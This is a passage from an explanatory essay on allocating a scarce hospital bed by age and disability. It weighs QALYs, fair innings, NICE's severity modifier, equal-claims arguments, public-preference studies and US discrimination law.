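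People who are likely to die early for other reasons face the same difficulty. A manual worker who can expect to die earlier than a professional of the same age gains fewer QALYs from the bed, so the unweighted rule gives the professional priority. Williams's weights would correct for this, while a defender of the unweighted rule has to accept it in exchange for more health overall.

### Double jeopardy

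B would at least gain fewer years than A. C would gain the same 40 years as A, and comes second only because of a quality weight of 0.7 instead of 0.9, a difference of 8 QALYs over 40 years. To tie with A, C would have to live for more than 51 years after leaving hospital. Saving seven patients like A would count for as much as saving nine like C, since each group would gain 252 QALYs.

Williams's weights partly correct the double jeopardy that Harris objected to in *QALYfying the Value of Life* (1987). Harris accepts that someone might prefer a short, healthy life to a longer one in severe discomfort, but that is a choice between two futures for the same person. It doesn't commit anyone facing a life of discomfort to agreeing that a healthier stranger should live in their place.

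Peter Singer, John McKie, Helga Kuhse and Jeff Richardson replied in *Double Jeopardy and the Use of QALYs in Health Care Allocation* (1995). They accepted that QALY maximisation gives disabled people lower priority for life-saving treatment, but denied that this is unfair. Like Daniels, they borrowed Rawls's idea of choosing a rule behind a veil of ignorance. Suppose you know you will be either A or C, with equal chances, and want the best prospects for yourself.

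| Rule | QALYs you expect if you are A | QALYs you expect if you are C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save A | 36 | 0 | 18 |
| Toss a coin | 18 | 14 | 16 |

The rule that saves A gives you 2 more QALYs on average. Singer and colleagues argue that if a self-interested person who might turn out to be disabled would choose this rule, disabled people can't fairly complain that it ignores their interests.

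Harris answered in *Double Jeopardy and the Veil of Ignorance* (1995). He rejected the assumption that lives differ in value according to their quality. In the table, your chance of being the one who survives is a half under either rule, and Harris argued that a self-interested person whose chance is no better than that would choose at random. In a 1996 rejoinder, McKie and colleagues maintained that such a person could consistently choose the QALY rule, because if your chance of survival is the same either way, you may as well choose the rule that would leave you healthier if you survived.

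McKie and colleagues seem right about the arithmetic, but it's less clear that it answers Harris. Unlike old age in Daniels's argument, disability isn't a stage that everyone can expect to pass through. Someone disabled from birth would never benefit from the rule that saves A, and the extra 2 QALYs are a gain only to an imaginary person who doesn't yet know which patient they are. Anyone who thinks C is owed something as an actual patient can accept every figure in the table and still want to toss the coin.

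Singer makes another argument in *Why We Must Ration Health Care*, a 2009 *New York Times* article. If life with quadriplegia is as good as life without it, curing quadriplegia brings no health benefit. The same reasoning applies if a new treatment could raise C's quality weight from 0.7 to 0.9 for 40 years. The treatment would gain 8 QALYs, the same amount by which saving A beats saving C. If the committee treats the two patients equally by giving C a weight of 0.9 from the start, both the difference between them and the benefit of the treatment disappear.

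Harris could answer that the reason to treat C's disability is that C would be better off, which can be true even if C's life was already as worth saving as A's. The drawback is that saving lives and improving them would no longer fit on a single scale. A health service needs such a scale to divide its budget between heart transplants and hip replacements, but a committee with one bed and three dying patients doesn't, so it could drop the quality weights and lose much less.

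### The National Council on Disability and its critics

In the United States, the dispute moved from philosophy journals into policy. The National Council on Disability, an independent federal agency that advises the president and Congress, published *Quality-Adjusted Life Years and the Devaluation of Life with Disability* in 2019. It concluded that QALYs discriminate against people with disabilities and chronic illnesses, because they place a lower value on treatments that extend those people's lives. It warned that insurers could use the results to restrict access to such treatments, and it recommended that Congress prohibit Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, from using QALYs. (Federal law already restricted their use in Medicare.)

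Quality weights can affect how much an insurer will pay for a drug. Suppose an insurer will pay up to $100,000 per QALY, and a drug gives ten more years of life to people with a severe disability whose quality weight is 0.5. Each patient gains 5 QALYs, so the insurer would pay up to $500,000. If the patients had a weight of 0.9, it would pay up to $900,000 for the same ten years. A company that charged $700,000 for both groups would get its drug covered only for the healthier group.

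Health economists replied that analysts use QALYs to compare treatments, usually for people with the same condition, and not to rank patients. They also argued that a low starting weight gives people more to gain. For example, a therapy that raises their weight from 0.5 to 0.8 gains 0.3 QALYs a year, which is more than anyone who starts at 0.9 could gain from any treatment. Economists also pointed out that insurers would still have to limit spending without QALYs, and might do so less openly. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a private organisation that assesses drug prices in the United States, defended the QALY on similar grounds.

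These replies work well for treatments that improve quality of life, because an insurer that ignored quality would have no reason to pay for them. They don't remove the $400,000 difference in the example, where the drug extends life without changing the disability. They also don't help C, because the committee is directly ranking C against another patient.

Critics also object to taking the weights from the general public, since people with disabilities often rate their own lives higher than others expect. Several participants in NICE's public dialogue thought the ratings should come from people with the condition, and in response NICE recommended continuing to monitor and contribute to the debate. Asking patients would probably help C get the bed. But it would also shrink the measured benefit of treating C's disability, for the reason Singer gave, so disabled people could lose out when the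 decision is whether to treat the disability itself.

### Giving every added year the same value

A more targeted repair keeps the quality weights for improvements in quality of life but drops them for added years. Erik Nord, a Norwegian health economist, and colleagues proposed a version in *Incorporating Societal Concerns for Fairness in Numerical Valuations of Health Programmes* (1999). The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review adopted the idea in 2018 as the "equal value of life years gained" and publishes the results alongside the cost per QALY.

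The calculation has two parts. For years that patients would have lived anyway, analysts count any improvement in quality as they would for QALYs. For years that the treatment adds, they use the same weight for every patient, whatever the patient's health. That weight could be 1, but the Institute uses 0.851, roughly the average for the general population.

| Patient | Years gained | QALYs gained | Equal value, weight 1 | Equal value, weight 0.851 |
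|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 36 | 40 | 34 |
| B | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8.5 |
| C | 40 | 28 | 40 | 34 |

A and C now tie, and the committee would have to draw lots between them. A different weight would change the totals but not the order. B still comes last because the repair leaves differences in length of life. By removing differences in quality, it deals with the disability objection in this case, but not with the objection based on age. If C's disability also shortened C's life expectancy to 30 years, C would score 30 against A's 40 and lose again.

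The equal-value measure also loses some information that patients care about. Suppose two cancer drugs each add ten years of life, but one leaves patients in constant pain, with a quality weight of 0.4, and the other leaves them well, with a weight of 0.9. The drugs gain 4 and 9 QALYs, but both gain 10 under the equal-value measure. An insurer using only that measure would have no reason to pay more for the drug that leaves patients well. This is one reason to report both measures, although an insurer then has to decide what to do when the results conflict.

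Using a weight of 1 is also inconsistent, because the value of the same outcome then depends on whether it is achieved in one step or two. Saving C counts as 40. If doctors later find a treatment that raises C's quality weight from 0.7 to 0.9, the improvement counts as another 8, because C would by then have lived those 40 years anyway. The total is 48, more than the 40 QALYs that C would have from 40 years in full health. But a single treatment that both saved C's life and improved C's mobility would count as only 40. Basu, Carlson and Veenstra (2020), in *Health Years in Total*, tried to avoid such problems with a measure that scores length and quality separately and then adds them together.

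These drawbacks are minor for a committee with one bed. All three patients will die without treatment, none of the options would improve C's mobility, and the only question about quality of life is whether it should count against C. A national health service would face these drawbacks much more often.

### NICE's compromise

NICE keeps the quality weights and the principle of gaining the most QALYs for the money, but since January 2022 it has given extra weight to health gains in severe conditions. It measures severity by "shortfall", the future health that patients lose because of their condition when they have the treatment currently available. Let N be the number of QALYs that people of the same age and sex in the general population can expect over the rest of their lives, and T the number that patients can expect with current treatment. Then:

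absolute shortfall = N − T

proportional shortfall = (N − T) ÷ N

Both use discounted QALYs. NICE's *Modular update* gives the cut-offs, and if the two measures point to different weights, NICE uses the higher one.

| Weight on each QALY gained | Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 12 QALYs | Less than 0.85 |
| 1.2 | 12 to less than 18 QALYs | 0.85 to less than 0.95 |
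| 1.7 | 18 QALYs or more | 0.95 or more |

A higher weight lets NICE approve a more expensive medicine. NICE normally accepts a cost of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY (NICE, *Modular updates 2026*, 2026), up from £20,000 to £30,000. A weight of 1.7 in effect raises the current range to £42,500 to £59,500.

NICE applies the modifier to medicines for whole groups of patients, but the hospital committee could use it too. All three patients would die without the bed, so T is zero and each has a proportional shortfall of 1. Each therefore gets the weight of 1.7, which raises the totals to 61 for A, 48 for C and 14 for B but leaves the order unchanged. The modifier also wouldn't give extra weight to a treatment for C's disability. If we take A's health as normal for a 30-year-old, the disability causes a proportional shortfall of 8 ÷ 36, or 0.22, which is too small to qualify.

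Age affects the weight when a disease takes away part of a person's future health. A child of 5 can expect more than 24 discounted QALYs, so a disease that halves this causes an absolute shortfall of over 12 and is given a weight of 1.2. People aged 62 lose about 6 QALYs when a disease halves their remaining health, and this gets no extra weight, although the proportional loss is the same. They would qualify only if they lost at least 85 per cent of their future health, which would leave them with less than 2 QALYs, whereas the children could qualify with about 12 left.

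The figures in this example come from *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights*, in which Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues analysed 555 decisions that NICE made between 2009 and 2024. From the age of about 62, people in the general population can expect fewer than 12 discounted QALYs, so patients older than this can almost never qualify for the weight of 1.2 through absolute shortfall, however ill they are, though they can still qualify through proportional shortfall. Among patients under 55, any group that reaches 0.85 on the proportional measure has already reached 12 on the absolute one, so the absolute measure determines whether they qualify.

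Absolute shortfall favours the young most strongly at the top of the scale. At 48, people in the general population can still expect about 19 discounted QALYs, so a group of that age could in principle lose 18 of them. But every decision that Wailoo and colleagues plotted above 18 QALYs concerned patients with a starting age under 20. Only nine of the 464 decisions made before 2022 fell into this highest absolute category, and most conditions that earned a weight of 1.7 did so through proportional shortfall.

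Across all the decisions, younger patients do not always have the larger shortfall. Average absolute shortfall falls with age but stays level between 40 and 60. Average proportional shortfall is about 0.55 for patients under 40 and peaks soon after 60, and the highest values are most common between 40 and 65. Many of the medicines that NICE assesses are for cancers that tend to develop in middle age or later and can take away most of a patient's remaining health.

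The severity modifier shifted priority towards the young compared with the rule it replaced. That rule gave a weight of about 1.7 to medicines that extended life by at least three months for patients with less than two years to live. Patients in the decisions that met it had an average age of 59, and all but one of the patient groups had an average age of 37 or more. Wailoo and colleagues found that 81 earlier decisions had met the rule. Under the severity modifier, 16 would keep a weight of 1.7, 58 would get 1.2, and 7 would get no extra weight.

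Wailoo and colleagues couldn't calculate shortfall for more than a third of the pre-2022 decisions they reviewed, often because the documents didn't state how many QALYs patients could expect with current care. NICE funded the study and employs four of its six authors, which gave them access to confidential data that outsiders can't check. Anyone can verify the age limit of 62, however, because it follows from the definition of absolute shortfall and the population's life expectancy.

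Some critics object to the compromise on behalf of older people. In *Equity and Applicability of the NICE Severity Modifier in Long-Term Late-Onset Conditions*, Eagles, Crathorne and Hogan reviewed NICE's decisions on illnesses such as dementia, Parkinson's disease and heart failure. They found, in preliminary results, that NICE has rarely applied the modifier to these illnesses, largely because the patients' shortfall doesn't reach the cut-offs. They work for the Alzheimer's Society, which has an interest in the result, but the mechanism is easy to see. Someone who develops dementia at 80 has too few expected QALYs left to lose 12, and may live with the disease for years, which keeps the proportional loss below 0.85.

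NICE could remove most of the influence of age by using proportional shortfall alone, but it would then have to treat a 95-year-old who loses one remaining QALY as being as badly off as a child who loses 25. If it used absolute shortfall alone, nobody over about 62 could qualify for extra weight. Taking whichever measure gives the higher weight avoids both results, but NICE chose the exact cut-offs so that the new modifier would cost about as much as the old one, not on the basis of a theory of fairness. Unlike Williams's weights, shortfall measures only future losses of health, so a patient who has been ill since childhood gets no extra weight for the health they have already missed.

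### What changed in 2026

NICE kept its cut-offs and severity weights in 2026 but changed the quality weights used to apply them. Lamb reported in August that NICE had adopted a new value set for the EQ-5D-5L questionnaire. The new set puts most states of ill health closer to 1 than the old one did, as Wailoo, Biz and Hernández Alava (2026) explain in *What is the impact of EQ-5D-5L vs 3L on NICE Severity Weights?* The dispute between Singer and Harris illustrates the effect. If C's quality weight rose from 0.7 to 0.8, saving C's life would gain 32 QALYs instead of 28, but a treatment that brought C up to 0.9 would gain only 4 instead of 8.

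NICE found the same trade-off when it tested the new set on medicines from 39 past decisions. The new set lowered the cost per QALY of cancer medicines by a median of 12 per cent. For medicines that treat other conditions without extending life, such as those for migraine, psoriasis and ulcerative colitis, it raised the cost per QALY by a median of 59 per cent. The second figure comes from only 11 results, and many of these medicines provide so few QALYs that a small price cut could offset the change. NICE therefore doesn't expect much effect on patients' access. However, NICE acknowledges in its equality assessment that some of the conditions affected can count as disabilities under the Equality Act. The change has therefore made some treatments for disability look like worse value, although it also gives disabled people's lives more weight when a treatment extends them.

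The new value set changed the severity modifier in only two of 57 decisions, lowering the weight from 1.7 to 1.2 for a medicine for children with spinal muscular atrophy and one for adults with bowel cancer. Shortfall fell more for younger patients on average, but rarely by enough to cross a cut-off.

A larger change may come from research into what the public wants. *Understanding Societal Preferences for Priority by Disease Severity in England and Wales*, a survey with 990 complete responses, found that people start giving extra priority at much lower levels of shortfall than NICE does, and stop increasing it once patients have lost about 65 per cent of their future health. Participants in NICE's dialogue thought the cut-offs were arbitrary, and some suggested a sliding scale. They reached no consensus on age. Many wanted extra weight for conditions that affect younger people, so that everyone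 has a fair chance of a long and healthy life, but were uncomfortable with older people losing out as a result. A minority thought that considering age at all was discriminatory.

NICE has since recommended exploring whether the severity weight could take account of factors other than shortfall, including age. Counting age directly would be a different kind of adjustment, because the present modifier uses age only indirectly, through the health that people of a given age can expect. NICE and the Department of Health and Social Care have commissioned a larger study of public preferences, which began its main phase in January 2026. The study's final report is due at the end of 2027, according to NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026).

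## The case for giving age and disability no weight

Fair innings, QALY maximisation and NICE's severity modifier all rank B last for the hospital's one remaining bed. Some ethicists think B should have the same chance as A and C, because they hold that everyone who wants to go on living has an equal claim to be saved, regardless of age, disability or how many years they have left.

### Why years left might not matter

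The best-known defence of this view is Harris's anti-ageist argument that people of 17 and 70 suffer the same injustice if they lose their lives against their will. The argument applies even if people know when they will die, since someone who knows that little time is left may find it precious because it is all they have.

Harris imagines learning that he has terminal cancer and about six months to live. He then has an accident, and the rescuers, who can't save everyone, pass him over because of the cancer. He calls this a double injustice, because the rescuers treat one misfortune as a reason to inflict another. The example fits a young patient with a terminal illness better than it fits B, whose future is short because B has lived for 75 years. The case for B has to rest on the simpler claim that everyone who wants to live loses the same thing by dying.

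Harris argues that insisting on a few more months when someone else could have decades is selfish only if the anti-ageist argument is false, because the accusation assumes that a shorter future matters less to the person who has it. A critic can agree that the person with months left wants to live as much as the person with decades left, and still think the latter would lose more by dying. If one person loses their entire savings of £10,000 and another loses their entire savings of £40,000, both have lost everything, but the second has lost four times as much. Harris's argument works only if death is a loss of everything in a sense that makes the amount of life lost irrelevant.

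The American philosopher John Taurek also argued for equal chances, but for a different reason. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), he imagines that he has a small supply of a life-saving drug. One person, David, needs all of it, and five others need a fifth each. Taurek would flip a coin to give all six an even chance, and would do the same if there were fifty people on one side. Most people would save the five because they think five deaths are worse than one. Taurek asks who they would be worse for, since each of the six could lose one life and nobody could lose five. He would save five valuable objects from a fire rather than one, because he could add up their value. But he cares about people because of what their losses mean to them, and he doesn't think separate people's losses add up in this way.

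Taurek says only that he would flip a coin, as Doggett (2014) points out in *What Would Taurek Do?*, but many philosophers have read this as a duty to hold a lottery. Taurek's arguments are meant to show that a rescuer may save either group, and he thinks it would be fine to give the drug to David simply because David is a friend. A hospital can't allocate beds by friendship, but it can use Taurek's reason for flipping the coin, which is that an equal chance seems best to express equal concern for each person and leaves nobody with grounds for complaint.

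Taurek was writing about numbers of people, not their ages, and his method could count against B. He compares what one individual would lose with what another would. In discussing a choice between saving one person's arm and another person's life, he accepts that he would prevent the greater loss if the two differed enough. If losing 40 years is worse than losing 10, A has a stronger claim than B, even without adding up losses across people. A defender of equal claims therefore still needs Harris's premise that A and B would lose the same thing.

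### What the rule would do

A strict reading of equal claims might require a lottery between a patient with an 80 per cent chance of survival and one with a 10 per cent chance, since both want to live. This view usually leads to a less extreme rule, which ranks patients by near-term survival, the chance of surviving the present illness if treated, and ignores how long they would live afterwards. A lottery or waiting time breaks ties.

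Suppose ten beds are free and twenty patients will die without one. With a bed, ten of the patients have an 80 per cent chance of survival and ten have a 40 per cent chance. Treating the ten with the better chance saves eight people on average, while a lottery among all twenty saves six. Harris wanted doctors to save as many lives as possible, so he has reason to prefer the first policy. Taurek's argument provides no such reason, because he denies that the number of people saved matters in itself. The usual rule thus combines Harris's view that all lives count equally with a concern for numbers that Taurek rejected.

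A, B and C tie because they have the same chance of survival, so a lottery gives each a one-in-three chance of getting the bed. The expected gain is 30 years of life, ten fewer than if the committee drew lots between A and C alone. If the committee used waiting time instead, B would get the bed because B arrived first.

The committee would also have to decide how long "near-term" is. Harris describes two dialysis patients who will both die immediately without treatment. With it, one will live for six months and the other for ten years. They tie if the rule counts survival to hospital discharge, but not if it counts survival for a year. Harris admits that many people would choose the patient with ten years and that such cases are a problem for the anti-ageist argument. A longer cut-off avoids the problem, but only by giving some weight to life expectancy, and therefore to age.

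Even a short cut-off doesn't remove the influence of age. Kuylen, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?*, discuss NICE's pandemic guidance, which counted the chance of survival but rejected life expectancy because it would indirectly disadvantage older people. Julian Savulescu and colleagues had objected that the chance of survival disadvantages them too. Kuylen and colleagues suggest that life expectancy is more closely linked to age, because being older almost by definition means being closer to death. They also think that saving a life differs in kind from adding years to one, since a patient either survives or doesn't. The point about age seems right, though the difference is one of degree. A fit patient of 85 may be more likely to survive than a frail patient of 70, but can't expect 40 more years.

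### The comparison with race and sex

A hospital that gave white patients priority could not defend the rule by showing that white patients tend to live longer. People who believe that all patients have equal claims to treatment ask why age should be different.

Daniels, who defends some rationing by age, accepts much of the comparison. He thinks it would be wrong to make older voters pass a competency test, to refuse older people housing or to hire by age instead of ability. Age doesn't show who will be a good tenant, and even a partly true generalisation is unfair to the people it doesn't fit. He also accepts that a hospital's policy looks biased if it gives dialysis to a patient of 64 but not to one of 66 who differs only in age.

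He and many other philosophers nevertheless think age differs from race and sex, because everyone can expect to be every age, so an age rule can treat everyone alike over a lifetime.

This argument works best for a rule that has been in force for a lifetime. A patient who was 75 in 2020 was 30 in 1975, when intensive care could do less for anyone and no pandemic rule gave them priority.

Someone who stays healthy until 75 also never uses the priority for an intensive-care bed that they had at 30. A defender of age rules can compare this priority to fire insurance, which is worth having even if your house never burns down. That is a good answer for people who were covered when young, but not for a patient who moved at 60 from a country that had no such rule.

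Giving weight to age may also reinforce stigma. Daniels describes a stereotype that old people are ill, which leads carers to misjudge their needs and contributes to placing them in institutions too early. If staff learn that older patients have the lowest priority for the last bed, they might also give them less attention in other decisions. Kuylen and colleagues report that during the pandemic, triage and "anticipatory triage", which happens before a shortage, probably limited hospital care for elderly people, especially care-home residents. This doesn't show whether a narrow tiebreaker would have the same effect, but it is a reason to worry about how staff would apply one.

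Someone who accepts all these replies can still use the fair innings argument, because B's age measures how much life B has already had, and a patient's race or sex does not. The comparison with race therefore shows that "everyone gets old" is not enough to justify a rule adopted in a crisis, but it doesn't show that counting age is always wrong.

### Disability

The defence that everyone takes a turn at being young and old doesn't apply to disability, since someone disabled from birth never benefits from a rule against disabled patients. C also hasn't lived longer than A.

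Only C's lower quality weight remains, and defenders of equal claims reply that C's life matters as much to C as A's life does to A.

If C's disability also shortened C's life expectancy, a rule based on near-term survival would still leave A and C tied, but a rule that counted life-years would favor A. Kuylen and colleagues cite Mello, Persad and White, who argue that counting life expectancy discriminates against disabled people but counting the chance of survival doesn't. Persad and White have each proposed giving younger patients some priority, so someone can reject disability as a criterion without rejecting age. A near-term survival rule can still disadvantage people whose disability makes them less likely to survive the illness.

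### A coin toss between 20 and 85

Suppose the last two candidates for the bed are 20 and 85 and have the same chance of survival. If saved, the younger would live another 60 years and the older another 5. Under the equal-claims rule, the hospital tosses a coin. Over 100 such choices, it would save about 50 patients of each age, for a total of about 3,250 years of life. Always saving the younger patient would yield 6,000. Many people would find it hard to tell the parents of the 20-year-old that their child had died because of a coin toss.

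In 1985, Harris granted that most people would want age to count in a choice between a two-day-old baby and a grandmother of 90. He also granted that there seems something unfair about a "grim octogenarian" winning a lottery against someone who has had much less of life.

One answer is that the choice will rarely arise, because a patient of 85 is usually less likely to survive intensive care, so a hospital following the rule would save the younger patient without considering age. The hospital would still need a way to choose when their chances are equal.

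Harris also argues against maximising life-years. If everyone is assumed to live to 70, that rule would save one 15-year-old, who has 55 years left, over two 45-year-olds, who have 50 between them. It would also choose a drug that gives 121,000 people one extra month each over a drug that gives 1,000 people ten extra years each, because the first yields about 10,083 years and the second 10,000. These are good objections to adding up years across people, but they don't show that a hospital has to ignore the difference between 60 remaining years and 5 when it compares two individuals.

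A compromise would be to use the lottery only when the difference in years left is small. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* (Lawlor, 2006) defends a similar position about numbers of people: the value of a fair coin toss could outweigh saving one extra person in a choice between groups of 1,000,000 and 1,000,001, but the numbers still matter and will often determine the choice. Similarly, a hospital could toss a coin between patients of 30 and 40 but save a patient of 20 over one of 85. It would then have to explain where it draws the line, and it would have given up the principle that years left never matter.

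A strict defender can reply that the 20-year-old had the same chance as anyone and was not wronged by losing. This reply is consistent, but it will mainly persuade people who already agree that the two patients stand to lose the same thing. The case is a serious problem for the strict view, but a much smaller one for a rule that ignores only small differences in age.

### What the public thinks

The largest body of evidence comes from dilemmas about self-driving cars. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, used an online game in which a car's brakes fail and players choose who survives. Researchers have since adapted the game to test language models. The 2018 study collected 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players were 49 percentage points more likely to spare younger characters than older ones, which corresponds to choosing the young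 about three times in four. This was one of the three strongest preferences, along with sparing humans over animals and more lives over fewer. It was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan, and stronger in a group that included much of Latin America.

The players chose to take part, so they don't represent their countries' populations. They were most likely to spare a baby, a little girl, a little boy and a pregnant woman, so some of their preference for the young may reflect feelings about children that wouldn't extend to adults like A and C.

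The game also gave players no way to say that age shouldn't count. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, put similar choices to about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain and offered roughly half of them a third option, treating both groups equally. When the choice was between children and elderly people, about 80 per cent of those offered equal treatment chose it. When the choice was between men and women, 88 per cent of those forced to pick saved the women, but 98 per cent of those offered equal treatment chose it.

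In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad and colleagues objected that only the two unequal answer options mentioned killing. When Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in a second study, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. Awad and colleagues also had data from 585,531 players who had used sliders to state how much each feature should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. In these data, the preference for the young remained strong, but the preference for people of higher social status disappeared. However, each slider started at a position estimated from the player's earlier choices, which may have influenced where the player left it.

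People who want equal treatment don't necessarily want a lottery. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that ignoring personal features doesn't settle what a car should do. Their participants mostly preferred impartiality, and the most popular way of achieving it was to let the car stay on course rather than choose at random. Keren and Teigen (2010), in *Decisions by coin toss*, found that people considered a coin toss especially inappropriate in matters of life and death, even when they agreed that everyone should have the same chance.

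Researchers studying hospital triage have questioned far fewer people but given them more time to think. Kuylen and colleagues brought together 22 people from south-east London for four two-hour workshops in August and September 2020. The participants strongly rejected both fair innings and a principle that favours people who have yet to complete their life projects. One pointed out that many people start new projects when they retire. Most wanted to save as many lives as possible, regardless of how long the survivors would live. They disliked lotteries and preferred first come, first served, though they worried that better-off patients would reach hospital sooner.

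This is close to the equal-claims rule on age, but not on disability. The London participants were suspicious of quality of life at first, but increasingly accepted it as a secondary factor, only in extreme cases and between patients in very similar medical condition. That could put C behind A. One participant wanted the opposite, priority for people with a lower quality of life.

*Public perspectives on COVID-19 triage protocols for access to critical care* describes discussions with 47 people from Ontario and Quebec in 2022. They too supported putting patients with the best chance of survival first. But the research on tiebreakers in those provinces found that most citizens asked wanted priority for people with more stages of life ahead of them. The Londoners and the Canadians agreed on putting survival first but differed on how to choose between patients when chances of survival don't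 settle the choice.

NICE's 2025 public dialogue was about spending on medicines, where the trade-off is less direct. Participants reached no consensus on age, but most thought life-extending treatments for older people at the end of life shouldn't get extra weight for severity. Others said older people had paid taxes all their lives and society had a duty to help them. Only 23 of the 30 people recruited completed all four workshops, so the dialogue is better evidence of the reasons people give than of how many hold each view.

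### Why a majority can't settle it

Defenders of equal claims would not change their minds if a perfect survey found that most people favour the young. An equal claim is meant to protect a person when others would rather save someone else, and it would offer little protection if a vote could remove it.

The Moral Machine results illustrate the problem with relying on public preferences. Players favoured the young, but they also favoured, less strongly, women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people. Bigman and Gray argue that if a similar game revealed a racial bias, people still wouldn't want to share the road with racist cars. Even the consent of those who lose out may not make a criterion just, because, as Daniels points out, people sometimes agree to unjust treatment.

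Public opinion is still relevant. Awad and colleagues accept that policymakers needn't follow the majority, but warn that policymakers who give children no special status will have to explain why and will face a backlash when a self-driving car kills a child. A hospital that tossed a coin between patients of 20 and 85 would face the same difficulty. If defenders of equal claims say that majority support for favouring the young doesn't show that age should count, they also can't use the Londoners' rejection of fair innings to show that it shouldn't.

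## What discrimination law allows

Discrimination law may prevent a hospital committee from adopting whichever of these views it finds most convincing. In many countries age and disability are protected characteristics, which means the law restricts treating people differently because of them. The restrictions differ between countries, and between programmes in the same country. When the US government negotiates the price of a cancer drug for Medicare, it may not use research in a way that puts a lower value on extending the lives of elderly people. Yet the US system for allocating donor kidneys uses each adult patient's age to help decide who gets priority for the best kidneys.

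### Age in American hospitals

The Age Discrimination Act of 1975 prohibits age discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. It covers almost every American hospital, because almost all treat Medicare patients. The Act has two main exceptions. A hospital may rely on a reasonable factor other than age, such as the chance of survival, even if this affects some age groups more than others. It may also rely on age itself if that is necessary for the programme's normal operation or for an objective set by statute.

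The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has turned the second exception into a test with four conditions. A hospital must be using age to estimate some other characteristic, and the programme must need that estimate to work. Age must be a reasonable guide to the characteristic, and measuring the characteristic directly in each person must be impractical.

The 6 points that B gets for age under APACHE II would probably be lawful, since nobody can measure a patient's chance of survival directly. A rule excluding everyone over 85 looks harder to justify, because doctors can assess frailty at the bedside, and frailty predicts survival better than age does. If the committee uses age to estimate how many years patients have left, it also has to show that the hospital needs to know this, which is hard unless the hospital has adopted the aim of saving as many life-years as possible.

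Fair innings fits the test badly, because a committee that ranks B last for having already lived 75 years isn't using age to estimate something else. The committee could reply that age stands for the opportunities B has had, but it would then have to explain why a hospital can't operate normally without comparing patients' past opportunities. However, HHS's regulations exempt age distinctions that an elected legislature writes into a statute on who can take part in or benefit from a programme, so a state could perhaps enact a life-stage tiebreaker that a hospital committee could not safely adopt on its own.

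In 2011 the committee that designs the American rules for kidney allocation proposed offering most kidneys to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. It dropped the idea after federal officials objected that this would conflict with the Act. The system introduced in 2014 instead estimates how long each adult would live after a transplant, using age, time on dialysis, diabetes and previous transplants. Broadly, the fifth of kidneys likely to last longest go first to the fifth of patients with the longest estimated survival. A patient of 75 will almost never be among them, even if unusually fit, because the formula doesn't include fitness. Older patients may therefore have little more chance of getting the best kidneys under the second scheme than under the first, but the second is easier to defend because it uses age as evidence of how long a patient will live.

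Officials have also applied discrimination law to triage plans. In April 2020 HHS closed a complaint about Alabama's ventilator plan after the state agreed to stop using it. The plan had allowed hospitals to deny ventilators to some people with intellectual disabilities, and HHS was also concerned that hospitals might read it as permitting age cut-offs. Patients have less power to enforce the 1975 Act themselves. They must first complain to the agency that funds the programme. If they then go to court, they can ask for an order to stop the discrimination but not for damages, and the order would do little for B if it came after the last bed was taken.

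### Disability and the value of added years

The National Council on Disability wanted Congress to ban QALYs from Medicare and Medicaid. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 had already restricted their use. It created the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, which funds comparisons of treatments, and barred it from developing or using a cost-per-QALY threshold to determine which care is cost-effective or recommended. The Act also bars Medicare from using such a threshold to decide what to cover or how much to pay. Both bans extend to similar measures that discount the value of a life because of a person's disability.

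These bans don't stop a university from calculating a drug's cost per QALY, and they don't apply to private insurers. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review can still publish such figures because it is a private organisation. But Medicare could not lawfully use a cost-per-QALY threshold like the one NICE uses openly for the NHS in England.

The 2022 law that gave Medicare the power to negotiate drug prices requires officials to consider how a drug compares with its alternatives. But they may not use comparative effectiveness research in a way that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as worth less than extending the life of someone who is younger, not disabled or not terminally ill. The first prices negotiated under the law took effect in January 2026.

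The wording clearly bars an official from giving B's added years a lower weight because B is 75. It is less clear about a drug that gives older patients 10 more years and younger patients 40. On one reading, each added year must count equally, so the drug is still worth four times as much to the younger group. On a stricter reading, extending B's life must count for as much as extending A's, however long each will live. Harris would prefer the stricter reading, but it would make it hard for officials to credit a drug for adding more years.

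HHS went further on disability in May 2024, with a rule under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which bans disability discrimination by recipients of federal funds. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Value assessment methods* (2024) bars recipients from refusing or restricting a benefit or service for people with disabilities based on a tool that values extra years of life less because of a disability. The rule was still in the Code in May 2025. It also applies to contracts, so a state Medicaid agency can't avoid it by paying a consultant to do the calculation.

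This rule would bar the committee from ranking C below A because C's years have a quality weight of 0.7 instead of 0.9. It would also bar a state Medicaid agency from refusing disabled patients a life-extending drug because a low quality weight made the drug poor value. The equal-value measure, which gives each added year the same weight for everyone, looks safer. But its use would be harder to judge if C's disability shortened C's life expectancy to 30 years. Each of C's years would count in full, but C would still lose to A because of a disability. A companion rule, also from 2024, forbids recipients to deny treatment because they believe a disabled person's life has less value. A committee that counted life-years would have to show that it held no such belief.

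The Code of Federal Regulations limits this rule to disability, so it does not help B, who would still have the fewest years to gain. B's best argument would be under the 1975 Act, but the hospital could answer that remaining life expectancy is a reasonable factor other than age.

Some members of Congress want a wider ban. The *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025* (H.R. 3864) would prohibit QALYs and similar measures in coverage and payment decisions across federal health programmes, including Medicaid. Kat Cammack, a Republican from Florida, introduced the bill in June 2025, and it went to two House committees. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. The House passed an earlier version by 211 votes to 208 in February 2024, but the Senate did not. If the current bill became law, officials would still have to decide which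 measures count as "similar".

### Tools that help clinicians decide

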